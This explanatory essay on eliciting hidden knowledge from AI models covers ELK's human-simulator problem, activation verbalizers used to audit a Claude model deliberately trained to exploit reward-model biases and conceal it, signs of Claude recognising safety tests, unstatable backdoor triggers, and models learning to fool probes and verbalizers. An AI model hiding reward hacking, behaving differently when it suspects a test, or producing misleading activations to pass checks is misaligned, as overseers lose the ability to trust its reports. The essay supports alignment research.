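"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras, locks and other devices. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera would show if a given plan were carried out. People can't follow the more complicated plans, so they judge each one by its predicted video, and the AI carries out plans whose videos look good. A plan that replaces the diamond with a fake could pass. The predictor must take the fake into account to predict the video correctly, so information about it should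 be somewhere in the predictor's activations. The researchers therefore add a reporter, which reads the activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?"

They can train the reporter only on scenarios simple enough for people to know what happened. Two very different reporters would do well on these. A "direct translator" finds the predictor's information about the diamond and puts it into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. If people judge all the training scenarios correctly, both reporters get every answer right and have the same loss. When the AI uses a fake that would fool anyone, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Mistakes in the training labels would favour the simulator, just as the plastic trees favoured "people would call this a tree".

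Christiano and colleagues tried to break the tie with better labels. The vault's operator, who knows about any tampering that a viewer would miss, could supply them. This fails if the AI uses a trick that no one understands, such as an obscure effect in transistors that corrupts a computer's memory. AI assistants could teach people about such tricks, but that might take far more computing power than training the predictor did. For instance, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computing power than training one that can explain why they fold that way. People could also try to adopt the predictor's model of the world. In the worst case, that model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people who used it could predict the video but not answer the question.

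Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. The translator needs only a kind of dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Suppose that model takes a million numbers to specify. The penalty favours the translator if the dictionary takes 100,000, but it favours the simulator if the predictor represents the vault atom by atom and the dictionary grows to ten million. ARC's *ELK prize results* discusses a different proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more. A simulator could satisfy this by using the predictor's activations as random numbers to choose among stories that all fit the video.

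These counterexamples show only that each method could fail. ARC deliberately looks for the worst case and assumes a much tidier predictor than a real network. The argument still matters for any system that describes activations in words, because a fluent and usually correct answer may come from a model of what people believe. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

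In 2021 Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress within a year, either towards solving the problem or towards understanding why it is hard. Nobody had solved it by the end of 2026, and Anthropic still gives it as an example of an alignment task that people find hard to supervise. Christiano returned to ARC in 2026 as executive director, and describes its current plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to find explanations of how a network produces its behaviour, use them to predict what the network will do in new situations, and then train it on those predictions. Such an explanation would be more like a calculation than a paragraph, so people might not need to put it into words.

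The plan depends on a computer being able to find these explanations about as easily as training finds the behaviour, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The work is at an early stage, and ARC has been running a contest to estimate the behaviour of simple networks with random weights.

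### What worded readouts have found

Overseers currently learn a lot from the reasoning that models write out before they answer, but models increasingly solve hard problems without writing it out. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better pretraining to better unwritten reasoning, and predicts that written reasoning will become a less reliable guide as models improve.

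Descriptions of activations could fill part of this gap. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested them on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had deliberately misaligned. Those researchers first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study listed 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as higher scores for recipes with chocolate and lower scores for advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so.

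An auditing agent, also a Claude model, had to find the reason for the odd behaviour. It succeeded only if its report went beyond listing strange habits and established that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon. According to Anthropic, agents with descriptions of activations succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the target's training data. Agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

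In a typical success, the agent got the target to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions of activations from the response, and found one that described the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. Sparse autoencoders provided a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the biases in general. An auditor with only that feature could label the habit accurately but would not know why the model had it.

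This is a real case of getting hidden knowledge out of a model, but several things made it easier than auditing an unknown system:

- The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already held information about the invented study. This may be how it found words for the concept, but it also makes it harder to tell how much came from the activation.
- The descriptions mentioned reward models only when they came from a layer near the middle of the network, where earlier research had found the concept. Descriptions from a later layer named individual biases but not their common cause.
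- The researchers changed the grading rules of an earlier study to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. They did this because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change also favours their method.

The success rate is also low. If each audit has a 12% chance of finding the cause and the audits are independent, ten audits have a 72% chance of finding it at least once. But on average about nine of the ten would miss it, and an overseer who didn't already know the answer would have to work out which report to believe.

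Simpler methods can also do better. When agents could search the documents from the first stage of training, they often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost at once, and the descriptions gave no further benefit. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* argues that the main comparison therefore makes the method look better than it is, though it accepts that auditors of large commercial models usually can't run such a search. In a study listed by MATS, a programme for new alignment researchers, reading the activations of models trained to keep secrets helped an AI auditor, but less than writing the first few words of the model's answer and letting the model continue.

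Descriptions have already been useful outside such games. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The descriptions showed that the model treated the user as a native speaker of that language well before it replied. The researchers therefore suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

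They also used descriptions to look for signs that Claude recognised safety tests without saying so. Anthropic reports such signs in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding, where Claude never voiced suspicion, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers counted a run if any of 50 randomly chosen tokens had a description that mentioned a test, so the percentages don't estimate how often Claude recognises one. Making the tests more realistic tended to reduce the signs. On a blackmail test, the descriptions revealed suspicion less often than Claude's written reasoning did, probably because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentences.

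All of these successes involve ideas people can easily understand, such as cheating a grader, a user's native language or being tested. They are evidence that worded readouts can uncover information a model doesn't state unprompted, but they can't show how well the method would work on a machine-only concept.

### What a model may be unable to state

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be "unverbalizable". Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that a particular trigger sets off. A coding model might write insecure programs whenever a prompt contains a certain string of characters, for example. The model may be unable to state its trigger even though researchers can detect it by other means. Descriptions might not reveal the trigger either, because the verbalizer is adapted from the same model. Fraser-Taliente and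 colleagues add that this hasn't seemed to be an obstacle in their audits so far.

A trigger like this one would be easy to express in English, since anyone who found the string could write it down. "Unverbalizable" here means only that the model can't put the information into words. An overseer who relies on the model's words faces the same danger as if nobody could describe the trigger, but researchers who find it some other way can then describe it and search for it.

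### Acting on a direction without a name

Overseers can sometimes act on a concept before anyone has described it. They need examples of the outcome they want to prevent, but not a theory of its cause. Suppose a layer has two units whose average activations are (5, 2) just before an agent damages something and (1, 2) before harmless actions. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first unit helps to tell the cases apart. An overseer can pause the agent whenever that unit rises above 3, halfway between its two averages. Researchers can then lower the unit to 1 in a risky case and see whether the damage stops. If it does, they have evidence that the unit affects the behaviour, even if they don't know what it represents.

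*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested the first step, reading a direction, on language models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and to answer normally otherwise. Linear probes on the activations, especially in the middle layers, could usually recover the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. An overseer with such a probe doesn't need honest answers from the model or a description of how it represents the right answer.

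The experiment shows that a probe can separate what a model knows from what it outputs. But people knew the answers to all the questions, so the experiment can't show whether the probe follows the truth or what a well-informed person would believe. The two differ only in cases like the fake diamond, where nobody can supply the correct label.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the second step, changing a direction. Their direction was the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt that said Claude was being tested and on a similar prompt that didn't. They added or subtracted it while Claude took other tests. On all six tests in one experiment, the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned testing more often when the researchers added the direction and less often when they subtracted it. This is partly to be expected, because the verbalizer reads the activations that the researchers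 changed. The evidence is stronger for three alignment tests in which Claude had also voiced suspicion in its own text, because it did so less often as the researchers subtracted more of the direction.

In both experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Schut and colleagues did find directions in AlphaZero without naming them first, but they could use the moves its search preferred to tell which lines of play were better. An overseer of a general-purpose system often has no such standard. If nobody notices a harm, there are no labeled examples from which a probe could learn to detect it.

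Suppressing an unnamed direction is also risky because nobody can predict what else will change. Researchers who suppressed the "coffee" feature could at least work out afterwards why the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". Without knowing what a direction represents, they would have to find such effects by trial and error. A linear probe can also miss information that the network doesn't store along a single direction. A verbalizer might read such information, but it might also make something up.

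Limited compute is a practical reason to use both probes and verbalizers. A probe takes little enough compute to run on every token. The verbalizer for Claude writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. Researchers could run probes on the whole transcript and then use the verbalizer to describe the few places that the probes flag.

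Either tool may stop working if developers train a model to pass its checks. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* warns that rewarding a model for activations with harmless-looking descriptions would teach it to produce such activations, regardless of how it then behaved. The same applies to using a probe this way. Current verbalizer training avoids this problem because the model under study doesn't change while the verbalizer learns to describe it.

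### Whether plain words are enough for safety

Words may suffice for oversight because overseers don't need to understand most of what a model represents. They need true answers to questions people already understand, such as whether someone has tampered with the camera. If the answer is yes, they can reject the plan without knowing how the tampering works. Christiano and colleagues argue that answers to such narrow questions may be enough even for a very powerful AI. It is easy to describe the missing diamond, even if the trick with the transistors depends on physics that nobody can explain. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the concepts in capable models should also be close enough to people's that such answers are easy to find.

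The opposing case is that finding those answers gets harder as models improve. Christiano and colleagues themselves think models may become less comprehensible as they reach and surpass human abilities. They worry most about networks whose concepts have no simple correspondence to people's, rather than just being finer or coarser. They also imagine an AI that predicts society using principles about how ideas spread, without ever referring to what any individual wants or believes. People could ask whether a plan would leave citizens free to make up their own minds, but translating the AI's concepts into a true answer might be very complicated. A reporter that only guessed what people would believe could then be much easier to train than one that answered truthfully.

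These positions share the premise that people can state many of the questions that matter. They differ on whether a model's concepts will stay close enough to human ones for anyone to get a true answer. The audits so far favour the first position for present models and familiar ideas, though the success rate in the hardest test was at most 15%. They provide little evidence about more capable models, because the researchers always either knew the answer beforehand or could check it afterwards.

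A better test would ask the reporter questions that an ordinary observer would get wrong, but whose answers the researchers know and have kept out of its training. A human simulator would give the observer's answer, and a direct translator would give the true one. Repeating the test on stronger models would show whether true answers become harder to get. The test would still leave out tricks that no person understands, because the researchers couldn't write questions about them.
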